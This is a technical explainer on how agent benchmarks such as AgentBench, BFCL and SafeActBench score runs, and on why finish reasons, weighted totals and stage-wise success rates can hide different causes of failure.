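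### How a run ended

AgentBench does publish something beyond scores. Liu and colleagues sorted every run by its finish reason, of which there are five:

- Completed: the run ended normally.
- Context limit exceeded: the conversation grew too long for the model. This happened only to two older OpenAI models.
- Invalid format: the agent's reply did not have the prescribed form.
- Invalid action: the form was right, but the action was not permitted or had wrong parameters.
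- Task limit exceeded: the agent used up its turns or kept repeating itself.

These are the shares in percent, averaged over all models.

| Environment | Completed | Context limit | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 0.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
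| Card game | 51.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 14.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

AgentBench reports why runs ended, which is more than most benchmarks offered at the time. Developers could act on some of this information. If over half of all database runs end because of a badly formatted reply, the format is worth fixing before the SQL. Liu and colleagues also infer weaknesses in the models' abilities from these finish reasons. They attribute invalid formats and actions mostly to poor instruction following, and exceeded task limits to weak reasoning and decision-making.

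That reading is unreliable, because a finish reason records which rule stopped the run, and the rules differ between environments. The database environment ends the run as a failure after one reply that matches none of the expected patterns. The card game gives the agent five attempts to produce a legal move. The household environment replaces a badly formatted reply with the most similar permitted action, which helps explain why it shows 0.0% invalid format. The models may have made formatting mistakes in all three.

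In one household task, the label "task limit exceeded" gives little information about why the agent failed. The agent had to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. GPT-3.5 Turbo opened cabinet 1, found only a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2 without walking over to it. The environment replied that cabinet 1 was closed. The agent apologised, reopened cabinet 1, found the cloth again and repeated this loop several times. It finally wrote the same message three times in a row, which the harness treats as failure by repetition. Liu and colleagues say that the model lost sight of its plan. The trace suggests two more specific errors near the start of the run. The agent chose the wrong action for reaching cabinet 2, then misread the environment's reply.

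GPT-4 solved the same task by walking to each place in turn. Halfway through, it wrote that the task had failed because there was no soap in the room. This wasn't a permitted action, so the environment returned a message that nothing had happened. GPT-4 kept looking and found the soap on the countertop. If the harness had accepted the statement as a final answer, the run would have ended normally and counted as a failure.

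The harness may also cause some runs to reach the limit. It drops the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds roughly 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words). A household task takes about 35 turns, so an agent could easily lose the record of the cupboards it had already searched. Nobody could distinguish this from bad planning by looking at the finish reason.

"Completed" is the easiest label to misread because its meaning varies by environment. Liu and colleagues define it as finishing in the prescribed way "irrespective of the end outcome". In the operating system environment, the agent decides when it has finished, so "completed" means only that it submitted something. There, 75.0% of runs were completed, but the average success rate was 10.8%. Since only a completed run can succeed in that environment, about six out of seven completed runs were wrong. The household environment ends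 a run normally only when the agent has reached the goal, so "completed" means that the agent succeeded. In that environment, 13.1% of runs were completed and 13.0% succeeded.

### The function-calling version

Researchers still use AgentBench, but seldom all of it. *Hephaestus* (2025), a paper on training models to be better agents, reports results on six of the eight environments, leaving out the card game and the puzzles. Later that year, in *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), including several of the original AgentBench researchers, rebuilt the benchmark for modern tool calling. Their version, AgentBench-FC, keeps five environments (operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and web shopping) and recasts every action as a function call.

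Recasting the tasks as function calls changes some environments more than others. The database agent now calls one function to run a query and another to submit its answer. The household agent has only one function, which takes the chosen action as its argument, so it never chooses between tools.

The overall score is now a plain average of the five success rates, over four runs of each task. GPT-5 scored 52.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 57.4% and GPT-4o 39.6%. These scores can't be compared with the 2023 ones. GPT-4 finished 78% of the household tasks in 2023, and GPT-4o finished only 28.3% in the new version, but GPT-4 had a worked example of a similar task in its instructions, and the harness repaired its formatting.

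The plain average removes the odd weight on the puzzles but can still hide differences between environments. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 39.7%, almost the same as GPT-4o, but it was 9 points better in the database environment and 17 points worse in the knowledge graph environment.

The highest scores belong to models trained on tasks from the same five environments. Zhang and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Their best model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 70.4%, and even one with 3 billion reached 60.0%, well above GPT-5. On BFCL, which was not part of the training, the 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 59.9 to 61.4. A model trained only on database tasks solved 0.2% of the household tasks, compared with 8.7% before training. Steel.dev's *AgentBench* page, a third-party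 copy of the leaderboard, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 58.9%, just below the 3-billion-parameter model, though hardly anyone would conclude that the smaller model is the better agent in general.

Zhang and colleagues also report how often runs were completed, again whether or not the answer was right. Comparing these completion rates with the success rates of the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, shows how much completion and success can differ.

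| Environment | Completed, before training | Successful, before | Completed, after training | Successful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 7.0% | 8.7% | 92.6% | 91.5% |
| Database | 95.7% | 48.4% | 99.3% | 72.2% |
| Knowledge graph | 74.7% | 35.3% | 94.7% | 72.8% |
| Operating system | 54.8% | 26.0% | 84.7% | 43.6% |
| Web shopping | 72.5% | 17.6% | 98.0% | 58.5% |

(In the household, success before training slightly exceeds completion, presumably because the two figures come from different runs.)

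In the database environment, the formatting failures that ended most runs in 2023 have disappeared. Before training, 4.3% of runs failed to complete, all because they hit the task limit. But about half of the submitted answers were wrong, and the finish reasons do not record why. Training then raised the success rate by almost 24 points but barely changed the completion rate.

Zhang and colleagues had to read traces to explain individual failures. In one example they describe, GLM-4 9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted the same knowledge-graph question about religious practices, and both runs counted as failures. GLM-4 worked out the right answer without using the functions and kept repeating it in a form that the harness didn't accept. Llama kept calling the functions with the wrong parameters and never got close to the answer.

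Some research on other subjects also uses parts of AgentBench as a secondary test. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a paper on making agents safer, uses 109 household tasks from the function-calling version as one of three tests of general ability.

Gu and colleagues' experiment with renamed actions raises a further doubt about the scores, because some models had been trained on recorded runs in the same environments. One of these models, AgentLM 70B, scored 50.2 in web shopping with the original action names, and GPT-4o mini scored 48.3. When synonyms replaced the names, AgentLM's score fell to 2.3 and GPT-4o mini's to 44.3, although the instructions still fully described each action. Models like AgentLM often kept using the old names. General-purpose models mostly handled the change, though GPT-5 mini's web shopping score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when the new names were meaningless symbols.

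## BFCL: checking function calls and weighting the categories

BFCL began as a test of single function calls. It has since added simulated conversations, web searches and memory tasks, so a model's overall score now combines several different kinds of test. The Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley, runs BFCL. Members of the team explain in Salesforce's *BFCL Audio* that they had trained their own open model for function calling and then needed a way to evaluate such models. The leaderboard was online by March 2024, when Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that Gorilla's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten.

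### From single calls to web searches

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard test existed before because it is hard to decide whether a function call is valid and to collect a realistic variety of functions.

The first version, V1, checked each call by comparing its structure with an answer key. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the categories. In "simple" items, the model has one function and must call it correctly. In "multiple" items, it must pick one of several functions. In "parallel" items, it must call one function several times, and "parallel multiple" items combine the two. Most functions are in Python, and some are in Java or JavaScript.

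V2 added functions and requests that companies and hobbyists contributed. BFCL calls these items "live" and the older, expert-written ones "non-live". "Live" refers to where the requests came from, and the checker doesn't run the functions in either group.

V3 introduced multi-turn conversations, in which the model's calls change a simulated file system, car or trading account. V4, which Gorilla announced in July 2025, added tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity. The web search questions require several linked searches, and for half of the questions the search results lack their usual short previews. The memory tasks test three ways of storing information: labelled entries, a database that the model can search by meaning, and a running summary. Format sensitivity is how much a model's accuracy changes with the format of its instructions and calls.

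### Comparing a call with the answer key

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a reimplementation of part of the benchmark, reproduces a complete test item. A user has a die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model receives one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the chance of success `p`. The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

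BFCL originally scored this item by running the call and comparing the results, but it uses call matching for most single-turn items. Llama Stack, Meta's open-source toolkit for AI applications, contains a copy of the checker from March 2025. It would treat an answer to the die question as follows:

1. It parses the call into a syntax tree, a structure that holds the function's name and, on branches below it, the name and value of each argument. If the text isn't valid code, the answer fails here.
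2. It compares the function's name with the expected one.
3. It checks that all the required arguments are present.
4. It takes the arguments one at a time and checks their types. `n` and `k` must be whole numbers. `p` should be a decimal, but a whole number will do.
5. It looks up each value in a list of accepted values. Here each list has only one entry. The model may leave out an optional argument only if the key allows it.

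The checker stops at the first mismatch and returns a name for it.

| The model's call | Verdict | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| `calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, k=5, n=20)` | accepts | |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=3/5)` | accepts | |
| `binomial(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | rejects | `wrong_func_name` |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5)` | rejects | `missing_required` |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n="20", k=5, p=0.6)` | rejects | `type_error:simple` |
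| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=60)` | rejects | `value_error:others` |
| `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)` | rejects | `missing_required` |

A plain text comparison would have rejected the first two calls, although both are correct. The syntax tree makes the order of the arguments irrelevant, and the parser evaluates 3/5 as 0.6.

The last call would also run in Python, which assigns unnamed values by their order. But the checker ignores unnamed values, so it reports `n` as missing. Models that use built-in function calling avoid this problem because each value comes with a name.

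For arguments that are text, the checker first removes spaces and most punctuation and ignores capital letters. "April 1, 2024" and "april 1 2024" therefore match. "1 April 2024" means the same thing but fails unless the key lists it. This clean-up can also hide real mistakes. It makes "final_report.pdf" and "final report.pdf" identical, for example. In a conversation from Salesforce's page, a model tried to move "final report.pdf" and got an error because no such file existed. Call matching would have accepted that file name. (Experts also disagree with some of BFCL's verdicts for other reasons, such as faulty answer keys.)

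If an item needs several calls, the model must make exactly the expected number. The checker then tries to match each expected call to one the model made, regardless of order.

### When no function fits

Some items test whether a model can refrain from calling a function. *BFCL-v4*, from the documentation of the third-party testing tool EvalScope, gives an example in which the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available function calculates body mass index. The model passes if it makes no call.

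This is easy to score, but a model can easily pass for the wrong reason. In Llama Stack's copy of the code, an answer that the parser can't read counts as "no call". A model that tries to use the body mass function but garbles the format therefore gets the same credit as one that recognises that the function is useless. So does a model that has stopped calling functions altogether, such as Goedel-Prover, a theorem-proving model included in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026).

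| Model | Simple Python calls | No suitable function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model | 95.75% | 80.00% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 10.75% | 95.83% |
| Goedel-Prover after a little training in tool use | 93.50% | 21.67% |

The theorem prover hardly ever makes a valid call, even when it should, so on the second test alone it looks like the most careful of the three. A little training restored its ability to call functions but also made it call them when none fitted. A developer has to read the two columns together to tell whether a model is holding back because no function fits or because it can't make the call.

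V4 also tests the opposite case, in which a function does fit and the model passes by making any call at all. This test has only 16 items and doesn't count towards the total.

### Conversations and missing information

The multi-turn part consists of 800 conversations with a scripted user, whose lines are the same whatever the model replies. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines how BFCL scores these conversations. In one of them, the user asks the model to convert 60 gallons to litres, then add 20 gallons of fuel to a car, then start the engine, and finally check the tyre pressure and find a repair shop if it is low.

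The model can make any number of calls on each turn, and the turn ends when it writes a message without one. The checker keeps two copies of the simulated car, and runs the model's calls on one and the answer key's calls on the other. After each turn, the two copies must be in the same state. The model must also have obtained all the information that the key's calls returned, and must have made at least one call if the key has one for that turn. If the model fails any turn, it fails the whole conversation.

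The state check allows some detours but is strict about details. In one conversation, a model failed because it reported a tyre pressure of "32.0 PSI" where the answer key had "32 PSI".

The 800 conversations come in four versions of 200 each. The base version gives the model everything it needs, and the long-context version adds much more text to read. The other two withhold something for one turn. In the missing-parameter version of the car conversation, the user first asks to convert "some gallons" and gives the number, 60, only on the next turn. In the missing-function version, a function the model needs is unavailable for one turn. Under BFCL's definition, the model should ask or say what is missing, without making a call.

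But the checker skips that turn because the answer key has no calls to compare against. BFCL did check the turn for eight days in 2024, until the developers decided to test only whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. A model that guesses loses nothing on that turn, although the guess can make it fail a later one. In another conversation, the user wants to buy 100 shares and doesn't name the company. One model correctly guessed Apple and placed the order. When the user named Apple on the next turn, the model had nothing left to do, so it made no call and failed.

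To measure what the official score leaves out, Liu and Han found 223 cases in which the missing item was necessary for an action such as placing an order, and paired each with the complete version of the same conversation. They averaged how often a model correctly attempts such an action when the request is complete and how often it correctly refrains when the request is incomplete, so a model that always acts or never acts scores 50%.

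| Model | Complete conversations passed | Incomplete conversations passed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.1% | 32.7% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.9% | 50.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 52.3% | 47.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.6% | 52.5% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.5% | 58.7% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.9% | 52.0% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25.8% | 22.9% | 67.7% |

The differences among the top six in the last column are small enough to be chance. Still, GPT-5.4 decided at least about as well as Qwen3.6-27B, yet passed 26 percentage points fewer of the incomplete conversations. Acting is sometimes right when a function is missing, because the model can reach the goal another way, for instance by copying a file and deleting the original when it can't move it. When Liu and Han gave credit for such workarounds, every model's score rose slightly and GPT-5.4 stayed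 first.

They also added an instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act and not to ask questions. Its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, while its rate of correct decisions barely changed. In most of the newly passed conversations, the instruction had stopped it from falling silent on a later turn. A developer who only wanted a higher score could easily get one this way, but the agent would also guess more often.

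The BFCL team has acknowledged part of this problem. In its spoken version of the benchmark, a simulated user answers the model's questions about spelling, because penalising the model for asking would "encourage reckless tool calls", according to Salesforce's page.

### How V4 adds up the categories

V4 combines five scores into one. If $A$ is the agentic score (web search and memory), $M$ multi-turn, $L$ live, $N$ non-live and $H$ hallucination, then

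$$\text{overall score} = 0.4A + 0.3M + 0.1L + 0.1N + 0.1H$$

"Hallucination" here means calling a function when none fits, and a high score means the model rarely does it. The item counts below come from EvalScope.

| Component | Items | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 665 | 40% |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 30% |
| Live | 1,351 | 10% |
| Non-live | 1,150 | 10% |
| Hallucination | 1,124 | 10% |

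More than two thirds of the items test a single turn, but they count for only 30% of the total score. In EvalScope's sample results, the agentic score is the average of a web search score and a memory score. Each of the 200 web search questions is therefore worth 0.1 points of the total, while a live item is worth about 0.007 on average. These weights are a deliberate choice, unlike AgentBench's, which depended on how badly the models of 2023 did. They reduce the influence of single calls, which Patil and colleagues say the best models already handle well.

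BFCL reports format sensitivity separately and gives it no weight in the total score, so a model whose accuracy collapses in an unfamiliar format loses no points. The effect of format can be large. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one model's result on V4 rose from 0.00 to 0.96 after a change to the adapter, the software that connects the model to the test.

As in AgentBench, quite different models can end up with the same total. Here are two invented ones.

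| Component | Model A | Points | Model B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 60 | 24 | 75 | 30 |
| Multi-turn | 60 | 18 | 50 | 15 |
| Live | 80 | 8 | 75 | 7.5 |
| Non-live | 90 | 9 | 85 | 8.5 |
| Hallucination | 90 | 9 | 70 | 7 |
| Total | | 68 | | 68 |

Model B scores 15 points higher than A on the agentic tests, which adds 6 points to its total, but it loses the same 6 points across the other four components. B is probably the better choice for a research assistant that searches the web and takes notes. For a customer-service agent that can change orders, A looks safer because it handles more conversations correctly and, when no function fits, calls one anyway only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for B.

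### Reading published scores

Many BFCL figures in research papers aren't V4 totals. The software's documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, warns that the summary counts any category missing from a run as 0. If a run included only the single-turn items and the model got them all right, its overall score would be 30.

Liu and Han's results, from runs between May and September 2026, cover only multi-turn conversations and don't use the official weighting. GPT-5.4 scored 34.0% across all 800 conversations, fourth among eight models. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* also leaves out the official weighting and reports accuracies for separate categories. Qwen3-32B, an older model, got 95.75% of simple Python calls right and passed 63.5% of the base conversations, 50.0% of those with a missing function and 38.5% of those with a missing parameter. It scored 16.13% on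 memory tasks with labelled entries. These results fit the observation in *Agent-Reflex* (2026) that a model can be close to perfect on non-live items and still fail in conversations.

### From a category to a cause

BFCL gives a developer much more detail than a single success rate. If a model does well on "simple" items and badly on "multiple" ones, it probably has trouble choosing between functions. The checker's error names are more specific because they apply to individual answers. `wrong_func_name` points to a problem with choosing the tool, while a missing argument, wrong type or wrong value points to a problem with filling in the call. τ-bench's reward and AgentBench's finish reasons don't distinguish between these two problems.

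An error name identifies the mismatch but not its cause. A model that writes `p=60` may have misunderstood the function's description, or understood it and forgotten to convert the percentage. A single-turn item also ends once the model has written its call, so it doesn't test how the model handles a failed call or reads a result.

Failures in long runs are even harder to explain, because BFCL tests the skills on separate items. Qwen3-32B scores 95.75% on simple Python calls but only 63.5% on base conversations. The car conversation can take eight calls. If the model got each one right 95.75% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete $0.9575^8$, or about 71%, of such conversations. Most of the drop could therefore come from occasional errors in individual calls. But the model might also write almost every call correctly and lose track of what it did three turns earlier.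 These problems need different remedies, and the category scores are consistent with either one.

Even the name of a category can mislead, because a model can fail a missing-parameter conversation without guessing the missing value. When GPT-5.4 attempted that version of the car conversation, it correctly asked how many gallons the user meant. Three turns later it left out the brake pedal or pressed it at the wrong point, so the engine didn't start and the conversation counted as a failure. Liu and Han looked at all the failed conversations in which a model had correctly made no call while information was missing. About half failed on a later turn because the model's actions didn't match the answer key. Another 28% had already failed before the information went missing, and 18% failed because the model made no call on a later turn that needed one.

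They found this only by reading the recorded runs turn by turn. *ToolRobustBench* instead disturbs single calls one stage at a time. BFCL gives less detail about an error in a conversation than in a single call, as Liu and Han's tests of Gemma models show. The function that locks the car's doors expects a true-or-false value, but the models repeatedly passed it the word "false" as text. The doors stayed unlocked, and the engine wouldn't start. On a single-turn item, the checker would have returned `type_error:simple`, and a developer could have fixed the problem quickly. In the conversation, the state check detects only that the doors are unlocked and the engine is off.

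## Why equal success rates can hide different failures

Qwen3-32B's drop on BFCL's conversations had two possible explanations, occasional wrong calls and losing track of earlier turns. If a run has to get through several stages, its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting through each one. Many different sets of chances have the same product, so a better evaluator wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

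### The product of the stages

Suppose a run must pass $m$ stages in order and fails as soon as it fails one of them. The conditional success rate of a stage is the share of runs that pass it among those that reached it. If $N$ runs start and $n_j$ are still on course after stage $j$, that rate is $r_j = n_j / n_{j-1}$, with $n_0 = N$. Multiplying the rates gives the end-to-end success rate $S$:

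$$S = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_m = \frac{n_1}{N} \cdot \frac{n_2}{n_1} \cdots \frac{n_m}{n_{m-1}} = \frac{n_m}{N}$$

Multiplying the stage pass rates cancels every count between the first and the last, leaving the number of runs that succeeded divided by the number that started. This holds even if the stages aren't independent, because each rate covers only the runs that passed every earlier stage.

Because $S$ is the product of the stage rates, no stage can have a rate lower than $S$. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time passes every stage at least 97% of the time. If it succeeds 60% of the time, a stage's rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

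Two hypothetical agents attempt 100 runs each. To keep the example small, they can fail only at choosing the tool, filling in its arguments or interpreting the result.

| Stage | A: runs left | A: conditional rate | B: runs left | B: conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | 60 | 60% | 90 | 90% |
| Filling the arguments | 60 | 100% | 75 | 83.3% |
| Interpreting the result | 60 | 100% | 60 | 80% |

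Both agents score 60%. If a developer made argument filling perfect, for example with better parameter descriptions, Agent A would gain nothing because it never failed there. Agent B would reach the interpretation stage in 90 runs instead of 75, pass 80% of them and score 72%, a gain of 12 points.

Perfecting stage $j$ divides the success rate $S$ by $r_j$, which adds $S(1/r_j - 1)$. For agent B, perfect tool choice would add 6.7 points and perfect interpretation would add 15. Argument filling and interpretation each lose B 15 runs, but perfect argument filling would add only 12 points, because 3 of the 15 rescued runs would then fail at interpretation.

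### Would the later rates hold?

The 12-point gain is right only if the 15 runs, given correct arguments, would get through interpretation as often as the others did. None of the 15 reached that stage with correct arguments, so the data don't show whether they would. If B got the arguments wrong because those orders were long and confusing, it may well misread the results too. The true gain could be anywhere from 0 to 15 points.

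There is good reason to expect less than 12. An agent might make 200 runs, half on easy tasks, where it passes each step 90% of the time, and half on hard tasks, where it passes each step 50% of the time. It passes the first step in 140 runs, or 70%. Of those, 106 pass the second step, or 76%, and 81% of the runs that reach the third step pass it. The rate rises because more of the hard tasks have dropped out by each later step, even though the agent is no better at those steps. Of the 60 runs that failed the first step, 50 were on hard tasks, so if someone rescued all 60, only 57% would pass the second step.

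The same problem has complicated research on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The model fitted data from the research organisation METR roughly as well as METR's own curve did, and Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

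Repeated runs of the same tasks help distinguish between the two explanations. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found evidence against a falling risk for five frontier models in an older data release. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that runs of the same task are independent.

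Fixing an earlier stage can also change a later stage's success rate by changing the input it receives. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) points out that machine-learning components, unlike well-designed software modules, are often entangled, so improving one may not improve the system. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes an image-captioning system in which correcting a component could make the captions worse.

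### Planning and grounding in a web agent

Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, scored the stages of SeeAct, a web agent that works from screenshots and the code of web pages. They used 490 recorded actions from 90 tasks in the Mind2Web dataset.

SeeAct divides each page into sections. In the planning stage, a model looks at a section and describes the next action in words. The grounding stage turns this description into a specific button or field, an operation such as "click", and any text to enter. Since several sections may produce a proposed action, a selection stage chooses one. The original agent takes the first usable proposal, and Röder and colleagues also tried letting a language model choose.

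| Model | Planning | Grounding | First proposal | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 62.9% | 48.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.2% | 52.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.6% | 52.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 52.1% | 28.8% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6% | 49.3% | 24.1% | 36.5% |
| InternVL2 76B | 54.2% | 49.9% | 18.0% | 26.5% |

These older models lost most of their accuracy in planning and selection and much less in grounding. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini had almost the same final accuracy with the original selection rule, but the new rule gained one of them 9 points and the other only 5. (The columns are accuracies on single steps, and since the stages weren't all scored on the same material, nobody should multiply them.)

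Röder and colleagues then tried to improve the early stages by giving the models a lettered list of the elements on the page. Grounding accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points for all six models. Final accuracy, when a model made the choice, rose for three models and fell for the other three. GPT-4o gained 6.7 points in grounding accuracy but lost 3.3 points in final accuracy.

The list made the models more likely to propose something in every section, even when the right element was elsewhere. The average number of proposals per page rose from 2.5 to 3.9, and the models chose less accurately when there were more proposals. They picked correctly 73.1% of the time from two proposals and 56.0% from four. A developer who multiplied the improved grounding rate by the old selection rate would have predicted a gain for every model.

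### Retries, loops and recovery

The simple chain also assumes that a failed stage ends the run, whereas real agents often go back. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a stage succeeds and $q$ the chance that the agent notices a failed attempt and tries again. If it may try any number of times, the stage's conditional success rate $r$ satisfies

$$r = p + (1-p)\,q\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)q}$$

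An agent that gets 80% of attempts right and retries after half of its mistakes passes the stage 89% of the time, and so does an agent that gets only 60% right but retries after 81% of its mistakes. A conditional rate can therefore hide differences just as an end-to-end rate can. When agents retry, the conditional rate also reflects more than one stage, because noticing a wrong argument usually requires interpreting an error message.

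Loops cause a related problem because an agent that looks up five orders goes through interpretation five times, while one that finds the right order immediately does so once. One remedy is to count milestones, such as obtaining the right order record by any route, instead of attempts. Multiplying the success rates then gives the overall success rate again, provided that every successful run passes the milestones in the same order.

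In a strict chain where every step has the same success rate, overall success falls geometrically with the number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared this pattern with a straight-line decline and a sudden drop at a threshold, using 10,664 runs by nine models. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, which can't happen if every step has the same success rate. Success fell fastest in a cipher task, where one misapplied edit ruins every later step.

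Most tasks give an agent more chance to recover from an error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 traces of agents working in browsers and desktop applications. Language models marked the errors and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help, typically within two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks. In one run, the agent typed a departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later and went back to the airline's site.

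Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. If every step had to succeed for a run to succeed, the second figure would be zero. Some of the unrepaired errors evidently didn't matter, so error counts predict failure poorly. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also found that successful and failed runs had similar rates of failed calls when agents worked through a company's software interface.

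Recovery also depends on the kind of error. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), agents with access to documentation recovered from 54.8% of execution errors but never from leaving part of a task unattempted. A failed call returns an error message that the agent can act on, but the agent gets no signal when it forgets part of the task.

Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. They suggest that agents learn from the first recovery. Agents may also recover more often from errors of the same type because they find that type easy to fix. Either way, the recovery rate at one point in a run depends on what happened earlier.

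A stage's success rate depends on the harness as well as the model. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models, varying where error feedback appeared in the conversation and the guidance and history around it. The same feedback could lead a model to retry, correct the call or give up, depending on where it appeared. Changing how the harness delivered errors raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but produced no measurable gain on a second set of 24 tasks.

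### From evidence to action

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured conditional rates in much newer agents. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, tests whether an agent establishes the necessary facts before it changes anything. Suppose a customer wants a refund for charge C2, which she says is a duplicate. The agent should confirm that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Reading that another charge, C1, was for $49.99 doesn't count as checking C2, even if C2 was for the same amount.

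The benchmark has 656 cases in six domains, including customer service, healthcare and smart homes. It divides them into five protocols.

| Protocol | Cases | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 86 | Judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action |
| V0 | 175 | Finish the investigation and take no action |
| V1 | 131 | Finish the investigation, then take exactly one correct action |
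| V2 | 132 | Take several actions in a fixed chain, using the results of earlier ones |
| V3 | 132 | Take several actions whose dependencies allow more than one order |

In the four interactive protocols, an agent has to make about six or seven specific lookups per case on average. A program replays the trace and records which facts the agent had established at each point, about which customer or object, and from which source. A case succeeds only if the agent meets every requirement. Three further measures show where runs in V0 and V1 fail:

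- Stopping early: the share of V0 runs that end without an action and with the investigation unfinished.
- Premature action: among V1 runs in which the agent tries to act, the share whose first attempt comes before the investigation is complete.
- Conditional action success: among V1 runs whose first attempt comes after the investigation is complete, the share that succeed.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in the harness associated with its family and in a shared harness, Inspect. They ran every case three times. The figures below are percentages, and the "All" column includes the other three protocols.

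| Model and harness | All | V0 success | Stopping early | V1 success | Premature action | Conditional action success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 67.2 | 63.4 | 34.9 | 60.3 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 63.4 | 58.9 | 37.1 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 65.4 | 65.7 | 29.7 | 52.7 | 45.8 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 61.0 | 59.4 | 35.4 | 47.3 | 50.4 | 95.4 |
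| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DSH | 63.0 | 49.1 | 35.4 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 57.5 | 56.0 | 25.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 66.0 | 72.6 | 21.7 | 58.8 | 37.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 63.9 | 67.4 | 28.0 | 60.3 | 37.0 | 98.8 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 37.7 | 34.3 | 62.9 | 32.1 | 66.9 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 41.0 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 31.3 | 46.3 | 93.2 |

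Most V0 failures are early stops. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 63.4% of V0 runs, stopped early in 34.9%, and failed in other ways in less than 2%. A state check would have passed all of the runs it stopped early.

In V1, agents that investigated fully before acting nearly always succeeded, except DeepSeek in Inspect, which succeeded 83.3% of the time. DeepSeek's overall V1 success rate is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's in the same harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol acted too soon more often and made fewer mistakes once it had investigated fully. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents usually carry out single actions reliably once they have the evidence. This conclusion is based only on cases in which the agents finished investigating, and those may have been easier.

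GLM-5.2 comes close to being a real version of agents A and B. Its V1 success is almost the same in both harnesses.

| Of 100 single-action runs by GLM-5.2 | ZCode | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to act | 99 | 63 |
| It had finished investigating first | 33 | 34 |
| The run succeeds | 32 | 31 |
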